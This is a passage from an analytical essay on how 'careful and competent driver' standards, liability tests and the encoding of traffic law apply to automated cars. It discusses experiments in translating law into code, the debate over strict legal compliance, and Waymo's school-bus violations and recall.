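This flexibility means that two manufacturers could base their safety cases on different definitions of a careful driver, one of which assumes a reaction half a second faster, and two authorities could accept them. Since countries recognise each other's approvals, a car approved under the more lenient interpretation could be sold in countries whose own authority might have rejected it. The requirement to take account of national differences reduces this problem, but only if the authority that grants the approval enforces that requirement for roads in other countries.

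### A careful driver in five numbers

A manufacturer that compares its car with a reference driver has to specify exactly how that driver reacts, so its evidence includes the numbers that legislators left out of the standard.

An older UN text shows how this works. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways and similar roads. It includes a simple model of a competent and careful driver, to separate collisions that the system should prevent from those it may treat as unpreventable. When another vehicle cuts in, the model driver behaves as follows:

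| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Notices a lane change once the other vehicle's centre is this far from the middle of its lane | 0.375 m |
| Time to assess the risk | 0.4 s |
| Further delay before braking starts | 0.75 s |
| Time for braking to build up to full strength | 0.6 s |
| Full braking | 0.774 g (about 7.6 m/s²) |

Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h and a vehicle at 70 km/h starts to move into its lane. The gap is closing at 8.3 m/s. From the moment the model driver notices the lane change, the calculation runs:

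1. The driver does nothing for 0.4 + 0.75 = 1.15 seconds, and the gap shrinks by 9.6 metres.
2. While the braking builds up, it shrinks by another 4.5 metres.
3. Under full braking, it shrinks by another 2.4 metres before the speeds match.

The model driver therefore needs a gap of about 16.5 metres. If the vehicle cuts in 20 metres ahead, the driver avoids the collision, so an automated car should too. If it cuts in 15 metres ahead, the driver hits it, and the model classes the collision as unpreventable.

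The result depends on the chosen values, as it does in RSS, an alternative benchmark. If the driver braked at 5 m/s² instead of 7.6, they would need a gap of about 19 metres, so a collision after a cut-in at 18 metres would count as unpreventable instead of preventable.

The model also covers only the response to an emergency. A careful driver might have seen the other vehicle drifting or indicating and slowed down before it left its lane, which would make a gap of 15 metres manageable. In *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that simulated tests in general concentrate on avoiding collisions and neglect the rest of good driving. They propose a framework that assesses behaviour both in single situations and overall, and that regulators could keep using once the cars are on the road.

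Waymo built a more demanding reference driver called NIEON, who is never impaired and always has "eyes on the conflict". The model estimates when this driver would start to respond, based on how surprising the other road user's behaviour is. In 2022 Waymo reported simulations of a small set of fatal crashes, in which its car took the place of the driver responding to someone else's mistake. Waymo's software avoided 75% of the collisions, compared with 62.5% for NIEON.

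The Department for Transport thinks that an ideal driver of this kind may resemble a careful and competent one "under some definitions", which seems fair. NIEON is more attentive than any real driver, because real drivers look at their mirrors and passengers, so beating it is better evidence than beating the average driver. But Waymo designed both the reference driver and the car, so a regulator would want somebody else to check the model.

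### Checking the reference driver

Such a check is difficult. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) describes a test of a published model of human driving on 3,279 recorded lane changes in fairly heavy motorway traffic. The researchers fitted the model to each lane change and placed it in the same conditions. The model crashed or left the road in 41.7% of cases and kept unrealistic safety margins in the rest.

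That model was designed to help automated cars predict other drivers, so its failure does not show that the models used for approval are wrong. But it could not reproduce what the drivers did even when the researchers tested it on the same lane changes they had fitted it to, which made the test much easier. An authority should therefore be reluctant to accept a reference driver just because its parameters look plausible.

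Even a model that reproduces recorded human driving perfectly may be the wrong standard, because the recorded drivers may not have been careful. Under the tenth British principle, any human data used for comparison should come from comparable places and represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding.

It may be difficult to find enough careful and competent drivers in recorded traffic. In the German motorway recordings that Maierhofer and colleagues used, most vehicles broke at least one formalised rule. If researchers excluded all of those vehicles, they would be left with a minority that may also have had easier traffic. If they kept the ones with minor violations, they would have to decide which violations a careful driver commits, which the data was supposed to show.

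Regulators are adding their own numbers. An EU law on approving fully automated vehicles sets parameters for the traffic scenarios used in assessment. China told the UN working party that its national rules would build on the global text with more detailed provisions.

In October 2026 the European Commission presented a study of possible warning signs for monitoring cars in use, based on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes in the SHRP2 dataset. Distance to the vehicle ahead was the best of the measures GlobalAutoRegs reported, with a score of 0.883 for telling crashes from normal driving. This means the measure would rank a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time.

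This is a sensible way to use a threshold, because a shorter gap only prompts the regulator to look more closely. But a manufacturer that knows the threshold will probably design its car to stay above it, which could turn the threshold into a following-distance rule in practice.

### Negligence by a computer driver

Approval does not determine who pays after a crash. In the United States, someone injured by an automated car may have to sue the manufacturer for a product defect. To prove a design defect, they often have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. For driving software, this could require costly experts and access to the code.

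The engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen proposed a simpler test in *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023). When an automated car causes a crash, a court would ask what an attentive and unimpaired human driver would have done in the same situation. If that driver would have avoided or reduced the harm, the "computer driver" was negligent and the manufacturer is liable. Otherwise, the manufacturer is not liable for how the car drove.

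Suppose an automated car hits a pedestrian crossing a dark road away from a crosswalk. Jurors would hear about the light, the speed and the distance, and decide whether a careful driver would have slowed down, just as they would if a person had been driving. The pedestrian's lawyer would not have to explain why the software classified the pedestrian as a shadow.

Koopman and Widen particularly worry about judging cars only by statistics for the whole fleet. A fleet can reduce total deaths while moving some of the risk onto a group such as pedestrians. Under their standard, the fact that the same software saved other people elsewhere does not defeat a victim's claim. The sixth British principle has a similar purpose, but it guides a minister and does not by itself give the injured person a claim.

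Other legal scholars had reached different conclusions. Mark Geistfeld argued in *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) that a manufacturer should be able to meet its design duty by showing before sale that its cars are at least twice as safe as conventional ones. Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019), wanted manufacturers to pay for injuries without proof of fault once highly automated cars were common enough.

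The three proposals differ most when a very safe car makes a mistake no careful person would make, such as driving into a clearly visible lorry. Geistfeld's approach could protect the manufacturer because the fleet as a whole is safe. Koopman and Widen would hold the manufacturer liable. Abraham and Rabin would too, and they would also make it pay for crashes that no human driver could have avoided.

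Geistfeld's approach gives manufacturers more certainty and rewards them for reducing the total number of injuries, which matters most for public health. But Koopman and Widen seem to have the better argument on this kind of crash. A human driver with thirty years of safe driving is still liable for carelessly hitting someone, and it is hard to see why a company should be able to use a good safety record as a defence when its customers cannot.

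Abraham and Rabin's proposal avoids a weakness of the negligence test, which requires courts to imagine a human driver in the car's place. This is easy in the case of the visible lorry but much harder when the car fails in an unusual way, such as by stopping in a live lane after a sensor fault. A court would then have to decide whether to compare the car with a driver who suddenly cannot see or with one who would never have stopped there.

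### No target for engineers

Engineers can reasonably object that they can't tell from "careful and competent" what to build. Industry respondents to the British government made the same complaint about any higher standard, saying that nobody had defined one or could measure it.

In the safety case, the manufacturer has to state its interpretation of "careful and competent" before the car goes on sale, and its engineers can design to that. If the authority accepts the interpretation, the engineers know it was good enough for approval, but not whether a jury will agree with it after a crash. A jury's disagreement could affect every car with the same software.

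Human drivers have always faced this uncertainty, but they do not have to write down their standard and repeat it across a fleet. Authorities could reduce the uncertainty by publishing which interpretations they accepted and why. These decisions could gradually make the rules for automated cars more precise, just as German courts turned a "sufficient" following distance into 1.5 seconds.

### Judgement before harm

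A negligence claim begins only after someone has been hurt, which is a serious drawback when thousands of cars may have the same fault. This is a problem for Koopman and Widen's proposal if courts rely on it alone, but less of one for the British scheme and the UN texts, under which authorities examine the car before sale and monitor it afterwards. The British minister must also publish an annual report on how self-driving vehicles perform. The Department suggests that the regulator could use the principles when deciding whether to investigate an incident or impose a sanction, and a near miss could be enough to prompt an investigation.

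Court rulings can also have more effect on automated cars than on human drivers. If a court finds that a manufacturer's software drove negligently, the manufacturer can correct every car with an update, whereas drivers rarely hear about a negligence ruling against someone else.

### A human yardstick for a machine

Several respondents in Britain thought the standard was too low for machines that never get tired or drunk. In the cut-in example, the model driver in Regulation 157 waits 1.15 seconds before braking, but Maierhofer and colleagues assumed that an automated car could react in 0.3 seconds. With the same brakes, such a car would need a gap of about 9.5 metres instead of 16.5. If another vehicle cut in 12 metres ahead, the automated car could avoid a collision, but the standard would not require it to because the model driver could not.

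The Department replies that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that such a standard would add to the international requirements and could delay cars that would save lives. The risk of delay is the most persuasive objection, provided that the cars are safer than the drivers they replace. The lack of a definition is a weaker objection, because "careful and competent" has no clear definition either. A regulator could require a car to avoid any collision that its sensors and brakes allow it to avoid. This would be no vaguer than "careful and competent", but it might discourage manufacturers from fitting better sensors.

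In its comments on a draft EU law, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) accepts comparing self-driving cars with competent and carefully driven cars, along with the state of the technology, but wants the required level of safety to rise over time through regular reviews. This compromise would let early cars enter the market under a human standard but require later ones to do better.

A human standard can also be too high in some respects, or fit badly. People are good at reading a police officer's gestures or guessing that a child will follow a ball into the road. A car may need other ways to achieve the same safety, such as driving more slowly near parked cars. The Department accepts that automated driving may "look and feel different" and may bring new risks in mixed traffic. An examiner who marks the car down for every unfamiliar habit would be testing how closely it resembles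 a person, when the Act requires only that it be at least as safe.

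## Whether different translators reach the same rule

British and UN regulators state the standard of care in words, but a manufacturer still has to put numbers into its safety case. In every approach, somebody turns legal text into conditions that a computer can test. If competent people translate the same provision and their programs give different answers, the text does not determine the answer, and each translator has made a decision that belongs to lawmakers. Agreement would be reassuring but not conclusive, because all the translators could make the same mistake.

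Each approach has to assume something different about this step.

| Approach | What it must assume |
|---|---|
| Temporal logic | Statutes, court decisions and commentaries are enough to define each predicate |
| RSS | Somebody with the authority to do so will set the parameters |
| Deontic logic | Coders will find the same duties, exceptions and priorities in a text |
| Ranking of duties | Lawyers agree on which duty prevails and on how much distance the duty of care requires |
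| Language models | The model's interpretation is stable, or a lawyer checks it |
| Careful and competent driver | Authorities and courts will apply the phrase in much the same way |

### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti asked 52 programmers, working separately, to write software that would detect speeding, one of the simplest traffic violations, and issue mock tickets. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy. They had two weeks to write the software, using speed data from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius and a list of speed limits that the researchers had compiled by hand.

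The researchers divided the students into three groups and told the first to implement "the letter of the law". Others worked from a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked for accuracy. The researchers also explained the specification aloud to the third group.

All the programs processed the same drive of about an hour. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*, a commentary on the experiment, their output ranged from no tickets to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. The researchers later put the high end at more than 500 tickets for a typical driver.

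Most of the spread comes from details that a speed limit does not specify. Suppose a sensor records the speed once a second, and the car is over the limit for 480 seconds of the hour, in 12 stretches. It exceeds the limit by more than 5 mph in three of these stretches, and never by more than 10 mph.

| What the program counts as an offence | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Each reading above the limit | 480 |
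| Each continuous stretch above the limit | 12 |
| Each stretch that goes more than 5 mph over | 3 |
| Each stretch that goes more than 10 mph over | 0 |

A sensor that took ten readings a second would raise the first figure to about 4,800 and barely change the others. Programming in some tolerance is also reasonable, because in the real data hills pushed the car over the limit even when its cruise control was set to the limit.

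The published range covers all the programs together, so it does not show how much the written specification narrowed the differences. The researchers still recommended that a legislature or enforcement agency write a specification and test the software rigorously. A specification can define whether consecutive readings count as one offence. The text of the speed limit does not define this, so whoever writes the specification has to decide.

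Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) adds that the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All but one said no, and she would accept it with a secret exception for herself.

The experiment used students with no legal training, and it is weaker evidence about self-driving cars than about automatic fines. A motion planner only has to keep the speed at or below the limit, not count offences, so 52 programmers would probably write much the same constraint. But translators differ again when software has to measure how badly a car broke a rule, as in a rulebook, or when researchers report violation rates. The Munich teams, for example, counted breaches differently.

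### Three lawyers and a copyright statute

Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding legislation*, ran a similar test with three legally trained research assistants, who translated sections of Australia's Copyright Act into Turnip, a programming language for defeasible deontic logic. In the first week they worked alone on four exceptions to copyright infringement, with up to 7.5 hours to finish. In the second week they spent two hours together drafting a shared list of terms, then worked alone on three other sections.

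The researchers compared each pair of coders by dividing the number of terms they shared by the average number of terms the two had used:

similarity = 2 × shared / (terms of coder A + terms of coder B)

They did the same for whole rules. They then cleaned up the code and measured the similarity again. The cleanup included making tense and capitalization consistent in the names, removing words such as "the", and repairing rules that would not run.

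| Average similarity | Week 1, no shared list | Week 2, shared list |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 4.3% | 57.6% |
| Terms, after cleaning | 39.6% | 84.9% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.0% |
| Rules, after cleaning | 16.9% | 38.7% |

Before cleaning, no two coders wrote a single identical rule in the first week. The measure overstates their disagreement because it compares text, not meaning. For example, "If A or B, then C" can be written in Turnip as one rule or two, and the measure counts these versions as different even though the program reaches the same conclusions. One coder also split the first week's sections into 106 terms and another into 47. Even if all 47 had appeared among the 106, the score would have been only 61%.

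Some of the differences affected the legal meaning. The Act lists matters that "shall" be considered when deciding whether using a work for research or study is fair. Two coders wrote this as an obligation, and the third left the obligation out. One coder also merged "research or study" into a single term, although an Australian court had considered the two separately in a 1990 case.

In other respects, the scores overstate agreement. Much of the agreement in the second week came from a list that the coders had written together, but they were translating different sections by then, so the effect of the list is hard to isolate. The coders also often turned a vague phrase, such as "sufficient acknowledgement", into a term and marked it with an asterisk to show that a person would have to interpret it. Two coders who do this are scored as agreeing perfectly, even though neither has decided what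 the phrase means. Similarly, if two engineers both write safe_distance in their code, the measure records a match even if one car keeps four times the distance the other does.

### What other statutes can show about traffic law

*Converting copyright legislation into machine-executable code* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2021) had already reported preliminary results from what appears to be the same experiment, so the two papers should count as one piece of evidence from three people.

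Later work has instead measured coders' errors and the time they take. In *Explainability by design*, Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025) trained coders at a workshop, then recorded both as they translated various legal texts. Each coder translates the law and some test cases, then compares the program's decision in each case with their own. This comparison catches conditions that the coder left out because they seemed too obvious. For example, a ban on running in a quiet area does not affect someone in a wheelchair, but a coder has to write that into the program.

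Comparing a program's output with its own coder's decisions cannot detect disagreement between coders. If one coder considers a gap of 30 metres sufficient and another requires 50, each program can still match its own coder's decisions in every case. Cristani and colleagues expect a team of coders to choose different words for the same thing, and they recommend a glossary, drafting guidelines and repeated testing.

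Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024) encoded an Australian statute on financial products. They report that researchers once saw legal coding as largely literal, but that recent work questions this and looks for other ways to interpret the text. Given the findings from copyright and financial law, ambiguous connectives, unstated conditions and missed obligations probably also occur in other areas of law and among people with legal training.

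These statutes cannot show how large the disagreement would be for traffic law. It could be smaller, because much of the traffic code is about positions and speeds, which are easier to define than fair use of someone else's work. But a copyright program can pause for a lawyer's decision whenever it reaches an asterisk. A car can't do that at 100 km/h, so its engineers must choose a number in advance where the Australian coders could put off the choice.

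### Several "equally correct" formulas

Qiu, Lu and Schafer (2024), in *Formalisation Memories*, an article in the Swiss journal Jusletter IT, argue that some disagreement is inevitable. Because legal language has open texture, developers will choose different formalisations of the same provision, all of them "equally correct". Their example is Rule 152 of the UK Highway Code, which tells drivers to go slowly and carefully where there are likely to be "pedestrians, cyclists and parked cars". In simplified form, a developer could write either of these:

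- G( pedestrians ∧ cyclists ∧ parked_cars → drive_slowly )
- G( pedestrians ∨ cyclists ∨ parked_cars → drive_slowly )

The three features can be present or absent in eight combinations. The first formula requires slow driving in one of them and the second in seven, so the formulas give different results in six. Under the first, a car may drive fast past children playing between parked cars if there is no cyclist.

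Qiu and colleagues have no doubt that the drafters meant "or". They still see a respectable argument for "and", because breaking the rule can contribute to a criminal charge and courts interpret ambiguous criminal laws in favour of the accused. A developer may also question whether a car company has the authority to correct the text.

The example does not quite support the word "equally". If everyone can see what the drafters meant, the second formula is better, and a competent reviewer would reject the first. The criminal-law argument is also weak here, because the Highway Code uses "should" for advice and "must" for legal duties. The word "slowly" is a much better example. One developer could take it to mean 15 mph and another 20, and the rule gives no reason to prefer either. Both formulas also leave out the word "likely", so a third developer could reasonably make the car slow down on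 a street where children often play, even when none are in sight.

### Different makers and different countries

Qiu and colleagues expect accidents if manufacturers choose different formulas. Human drivers also interpret rules differently, but when they see someone driving fast on a wet road, they understand that this person has a different idea of reasonable care and compensate. Qiu and colleagues say automated cars lack this ability.

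This seems overstated. A car can measure another vehicle's speed and leave more room, whatever the reason for that speed. The danger is greater when a car's software assumes how others will behave, for example that the car ahead will brake at no more than 5 m/s², when another maker's software brakes at 8 m/s².

The difference is more dangerous for pedestrians. Suppose two makers interpret the same sentence of the code differently, so that on a street with parked cars but no cyclists, one maker's car drives at 30 mph and the other's at 20 mph. If both cars react in half a second and brake at 7 m/s², the first needs about 20 metres to stop and the second about 10. Only the second could stop before reaching a child who runs out 15 metres ahead.

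A second problem is that traffic rules differ between countries. A German who has always driven on the right can adapt to British roads fairly quickly, but Qiu and colleagues doubt that a car programmed with a single set of rules could do the same, because inconsistent rules are hard to handle in formal logic. Storing each country's rules separately, as *DriveMCP* does, solves most of this problem.

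A car can still break the following-distance rule just by crossing a border, even if nobody has driven badly. Suppose a car at 100 km/h keeps the 1.5 seconds that German courts require, or about 42 metres, and enters a country that requires two seconds, or about 56 metres. It is immediately 14 metres too close. If the rule is a hard constraint, the planner has no lawful plan, just as after a cut-in. The engineers would have to let the car widen the gap gradually after crossing or start widening it before the border, and neither country's law is likely to specify which.

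### Would an official version help?

The obvious remedy is for the state to publish its own machine-readable traffic code. The OECD's *Consultation on the digital provision of law* (2026) supports moving in this general direction. It warns of duplicated work, inconsistent implementations and dependence on individual providers, and asks whether governments will keep control of the legal logic behind their digital systems. It lists initiatives in seven countries, including Germany, Japan and the Netherlands.

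An official version could settle whether Rule 152 means "and" or "or". It could also define "slowly", but only if its drafters may add to the rule. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, quotes a writer named Waddington, who says that coding should be traceable to the legislation and should not add assumptions about how to implement it. On this view, the official code would contain drive_slowly and safe_distance without defining them, and manufacturers would keep choosing the numbers. If the drafters added numbers, they would be making new rules and would need the legal power to do so.

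Governments make mistakes too. Witt and colleagues cite Australia's "robodebt" system, in which errors in automated welfare assessments led to hundreds of thousands of false debts and a settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion. A mistake in an official traffic code would affect every manufacturer's cars at once. But because all the cars would share the mistake, it would also be easier to find and correct, provided someone checks for it.

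A regulator could instead leave the traffic code in words and publish only the thresholds. This is the most direct way to resolve disagreement about numbers. But if every car keeps the German courts' 1.5-second gap in all weather, the translations will match and all the cars may still be too close on ice. The regulator would need to publish thresholds that vary with speed, road surface and visibility, and to say what a car should do when its sensors cannot tell how slippery the road is.

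### Better methods for the translators

Witt and colleagues want every coding team to include expertise in the relevant area of law, statutory interpretation and programming. A lawyer would probably have caught the missing "shall", and an engineer can point out when a sensor cannot detect something the lawyer takes for granted. Lawyers have to approve the formulas but are unlikely to know the notation, a problem Bartolini, Lenzini and Santos met when they worked on a formal version of the EU's data protection law. Maierhofer and colleagues dealt with this by writing each rule in exact prose first. Joint work should reduce plain errors, but two mixed teams could still choose different distances, each with a lawyer's approval.

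Structured natural language, such as Logical English, goes further by limiting the sentences that a drafter may write. A format that requires a choice between "any of" and "all of" would make the drafter resolve the ambiguity in Rule 152 in the first draft. It would not make vague words precise, though, because "the car must keep a safe distance" is a well-formed structured sentence.

Qiu and colleagues doubt that standardisation will happen. They see little political will for it internationally, and they think national standards bodies lack the expertise and resources to prescribe formulas for laws that keep changing. They propose a shared "formalisation memory" instead, modelled on the databases in which translators store past translations. It would hold each legal phrase with its formula, any rival formulas, and the reasons for them. Developers could still choose either version of Rule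 152, but they would know about the other one and would arguably have to record why they rejected it.

This would cost little and would give courts something to examine after a crash, but it would not by itself make manufacturers agree. The article also cites critics of similar libraries for legislative drafting, who warn that a mistake in a popular template can spread through the whole legal system.

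### Who may choose the numbers

The researchers who ran the speed-limit experiment were wary of leaving the choice to contractors. Robohub reports that they thought seemingly minor details can change the outcome so much that someone with rule-making authority needs to decide. They suggested a committee to set standards for automated enforcement, with its code open to inspection.

Witt and colleagues explain that under Australia's constitution, only the courts can conclusively say what a statute means. Any coded version of a statute is therefore one interpretation, however official it looks. The courts may decide only actual disputes about rights and duties, so an engineer cannot ask them in advance whether 30 metres is enough.

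Legislators could fill the gap by giving a regulator the power to set thresholds for automated cars, which seems the best option. Unlike a manufacturer's engineers, a regulator can consult the public and revise a figure when crash data show it is wrong, and it answers to a minister. Industry bodies such as the IEEE have more technical knowledge, and a regulator could start from their work, but nobody elected them to decide how much risk a pedestrian should bear.

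Meeting the regulator's figure should probably be necessary for approval but not a complete defence in court. Otherwise a car that kept the official distance in thick fog could not be faulted in court, and Hart's warning about settling unforeseen cases in advance would apply in full. Treating the figure only as a minimum would, however, leave the uncertainty about juries.

### An experiment that would settle more

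None of these experiments had several qualified teams translate the same traffic provisions and then compared how their programs judged the same driving. Such a test would be fairly cheap. Ten teams, each with a traffic lawyer and an engineer, could independently translate the same 20 provisions, some containing numbers and others containing words such as "reasonable". The organisers would run all the programs on the same recordings, plus invented scenes of rare events, and ask a panel of traffic judges to rule on a sample.

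They would have to allow for agreement by chance. Suppose two formulas for unnecessary braking each flag 5% of vehicles but never the same ones. They agree about 90% of the vehicles, which sounds good, although they disagree about every vehicle that either of them flags. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so κ is about −0.05, which means agreement is slightly worse than chance. A κ of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

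The comparison with the judges matters most. If the teams disagree with one another where the judges agree, the problem is in the coding, and glossaries, mixed teams and structured language should help. If the teams and the judges both disagree about the same gaps, better coding will not help, because the law is not yet settled and someone with authority has to settle it. The teams will probably agree closely on stop signs and speed limits and differ widely on following distance, but the existing evidence is too thin to say how widely.

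## Whether a car should ever break the letter of the law

Even when the people translating a traffic law into rules agree on what it requires, a developer must decide whether the car should always comply. The dispute is about ordinary driving, since few people object to crossing a line to avoid a collision. Many people drive slightly over the limit or cross a solid line to pass a double-parked van, and a car that never does either will sometimes hold up the traffic behind it.

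In *Ethics of automated vehicles*, Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) examined whether a self-driving car should ever exceed the speed limit or mount the kerb. They used published answers to a British Law Commission consultation, whose 178 respondents included car makers, police forces and charities, and informally asked experts they knew. They found no consensus on either question.

### The case for strict compliance

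A car that speeds to keep up with traffic has no obvious legal defence, because necessity covers emergencies and a delay is not one. Reed and colleagues note that speeding can be a strict-liability offence, so a prosecutor has to prove only the car's speed, not anyone's intent. Human drivers who do 33 mph in a 30 mph zone usually get away with it because nobody measures their speed. An automated car records its own speed, so its maker would have a record of every offence, and would have planned those offences if it had programmed the car to do 33 mph.

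Strict compliance also keeps lawmakers in control of how people and machines behave on the road. Some respondents feared that any tolerance would become the real speed limit. If a company let its whole fleet drive at 35 mph in 30 mph zones, it would in effect raise the limit for those cars without consulting the people who live there. The extra 5 mph matters because a car braking from 35 mph would still be moving at about 20 mph at the point where one braking from 30 mph would stop, if both react in half a second and brake at 7 m/s².

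Respondents also argued that the usual tolerances for speeding exist because old speedometers were inaccurate and people's attention lapses, and that neither reason justifies letting a self-driving car speed. In their view, a driver who can complete a manoeuvre only by speeding should not have started it.

### The case for flexibility

Supporters of flexibility reply that a car that always obeys the speed limit can make the road less safe. If everyone else is going faster, drivers behind may become frustrated and overtake dangerously. Some respondents therefore wanted automated cars to match the speed of the traffic, though none supported going much faster than the limit, or speeding just because a passenger asked. One proposal would allow speeding for at most five or ten seconds. That is long enough to finish overtaking but not to keep up with traffic, which is the main purpose of allowing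 flexibility.

A related argument is that other people need to predict what the car will do. Reed and colleagues cite Goodall, who found that automated vehicles were 4.8 times more likely than human-driven ones to be struck from behind. Goodall thought that where and when they stopped at intersections probably contributed. The figure does not show how much of the risk came from obeying the law and how much from clumsy braking. Predictability can also favour strict compliance, since other road users may come to expect automated cars to always keep to the speed limit.

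The best argument for flexibility may be that lawmakers wrote the rules knowing that police would use discretion. Officers often ignore small breaches or only give a warning, so a car that never exceeds the speed limit follows a stricter rule than human drivers face in practice. But this discretion belongs to the police, and a legislature that lets officers overlook slight speeding has not given manufacturers permission to design cars that speed.

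Some of the examples are weaker than they look. Respondents suggested that a car entering a lower limit might briefly exceed it to avoid braking sharply, but a car with a good map could slow down earlier. To go from 60 to 30 mph at a gentle 1.5 m/s², it would have to start braking about 180 metres before the sign.

The double-parked van is a better example. If the traffic code lets drivers cross the line to pass an obstruction, the car may not be breaking the law, and D'Amato and colleagues would allow it. If the code has no such exception, a strictly compliant car must wait until the van leaves. Drivers behind may then try to pass both vehicles, which keeps them in the oncoming lane for longer. So even a rule against breaking the law for convenience can make the road less safe.

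Respondents were less willing to let a car mount the kerb as the reason moved from safety towards convenience. Most accepted it as a last resort to avoid a collision, and a small majority accepted it at low speed to let an emergency vehicle pass, but only about a third accepted it to keep traffic moving. The respondents chose to take part, so these shares do not measure public opinion.

### Who should authorise a departure

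An expert group advising the European Commission addressed the question in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černý and colleagues, 2020). Its fourth recommendation treats traffic rules as a means to safety, so greater safety may sometimes require breaking them. The group wanted policymakers and researchers to use manufacturers' data to find such situations, and then choose one of three responses:

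- change the rule, so that the car can act safely without breaking it
- have the car hand control to a person, who decides whether to break the rule
- let the car break the rule if it can explain why, and leave the courts to judge whether safety justified it

The group said comfort or efficiency should not justify breaking a traffic law. This rules out speeding to save time and, on a literal reading, crossing a solid line just to get past a van. Handing control to a person would not make the crossing lawful.

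Changing the rule seems the best response to situations that recur every day. For example, a legislature could let any driver cross a solid line at low speed to pass a stationary vehicle when the opposite lane is clear. Developers would then have a condition to program, and lawmakers would still decide when crossing is allowed. This works less well for rare situations, because nobody can list them all in advance.

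Reed and colleagues think that this problem is too large for new rules to solve. They want legislators, after public consultation, to approve an "ethical goal function", which would score the car's possible actions mathematically, with safety as the main consideration. The car would pick the action with the highest score. In the case of the van, it would compare the risk of crossing with the risk of waiting. Three of the five researchers, including Reed, also belonged to the EU expert group, so the paper develops the group's recommendation and is not independent support for it.

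The proposal would at least stop each manufacturer from choosing its own exceptions. But the paper doesn't include the proposed function, and writing one would require the same disputed numbers as any other approach. If the function applied all the time, it would also treat every traffic violation as a penalty that the car could accept in exchange for a faster trip.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

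American states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children. Waymo's robotaxis have repeatedly broken this rule, even though it is explicit and waiting delays a car by only a minute or so.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A robotaxi with no safety operator came out of a side street and stopped for a bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and continued along the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation in October.

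In December, Waymo explained the cause of such incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already made the cars stop for school buses and had features to stop them holding up "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. After an August 2025 release changed how it predicted other road users' behaviour, the software sometimes wrongly classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and moved the car off to clear the road.

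The software therefore contained the rule, and the car had detected the bus and begun to stop or yield. But the software made a mistaken prediction and ranked making way above staying still. Nothing in the recall report suggests that anyone at Waymo meant to permit illegal passing, but a feature meant to help traffic flow caused it. Waymo's remedy changed the ranking. The features had existed before August without causing this behaviour, so a wrong ranking can stay hidden until an update to another part of the software exposes it.

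The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which had received the new software by 17 November 2025. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo, Topka (2025) mentions 19 incidents documented by the school district in Austin, Texas. Public documents do not show whether all 19 had the same cause.

Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the school district's complaint that five of the violations happened after Waymo wrote to it on 5 November to reassure it about software updates. Some of those cars may not yet have had the update, but that cannot explain later incidents. Education Week (2026) reports that the district's count reached 23 by late January and that violations continued after the December recall.

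Waymo considered its software fixes sufficient and would not suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall* reports that the company also said the updates had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. To check this claim, a researcher would need to know how many stopped buses the cars had encountered.

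The immediate cause of one later incident was different: a remote worker's answer. On 12 January 2026, a robotaxi in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, also reports that five other vehicles passed the same bus.

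This was a factual error, in which the software could not determine whether the signals were active and a person gave it the wrong answer. It also shows a risk in the EU group's second response, which is to hand the decision to a person. The group had warned that operators need enough time and information to decide responsibly.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether Waymo's software update had fixed the school bus violations. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo finished the update, and that schools in Atlanta had recorded six. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA keeps the total confidential, and that Waymo says it has received no citations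 since March.

The fix may have reduced the weekly rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. The faulty software reached most cars in mid-September 2025, about nine weeks before the update was complete, and schools were open for roughly 35 of the 50 weeks after the update. If NHTSA counted incidents throughout and the weekly rate had stayed the same, about 80% would have come after the fix. If the true share was 60%, the rate fell by about 60%. Without the total number of incidents, their dates and the size of the fleet, nobody outside Waymo and NHTSA can tell whether it did. Public documents also don't show how many of the later incidents came from the old fault, from perception errors or from remote workers.

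### Tesla's driver-assistance system

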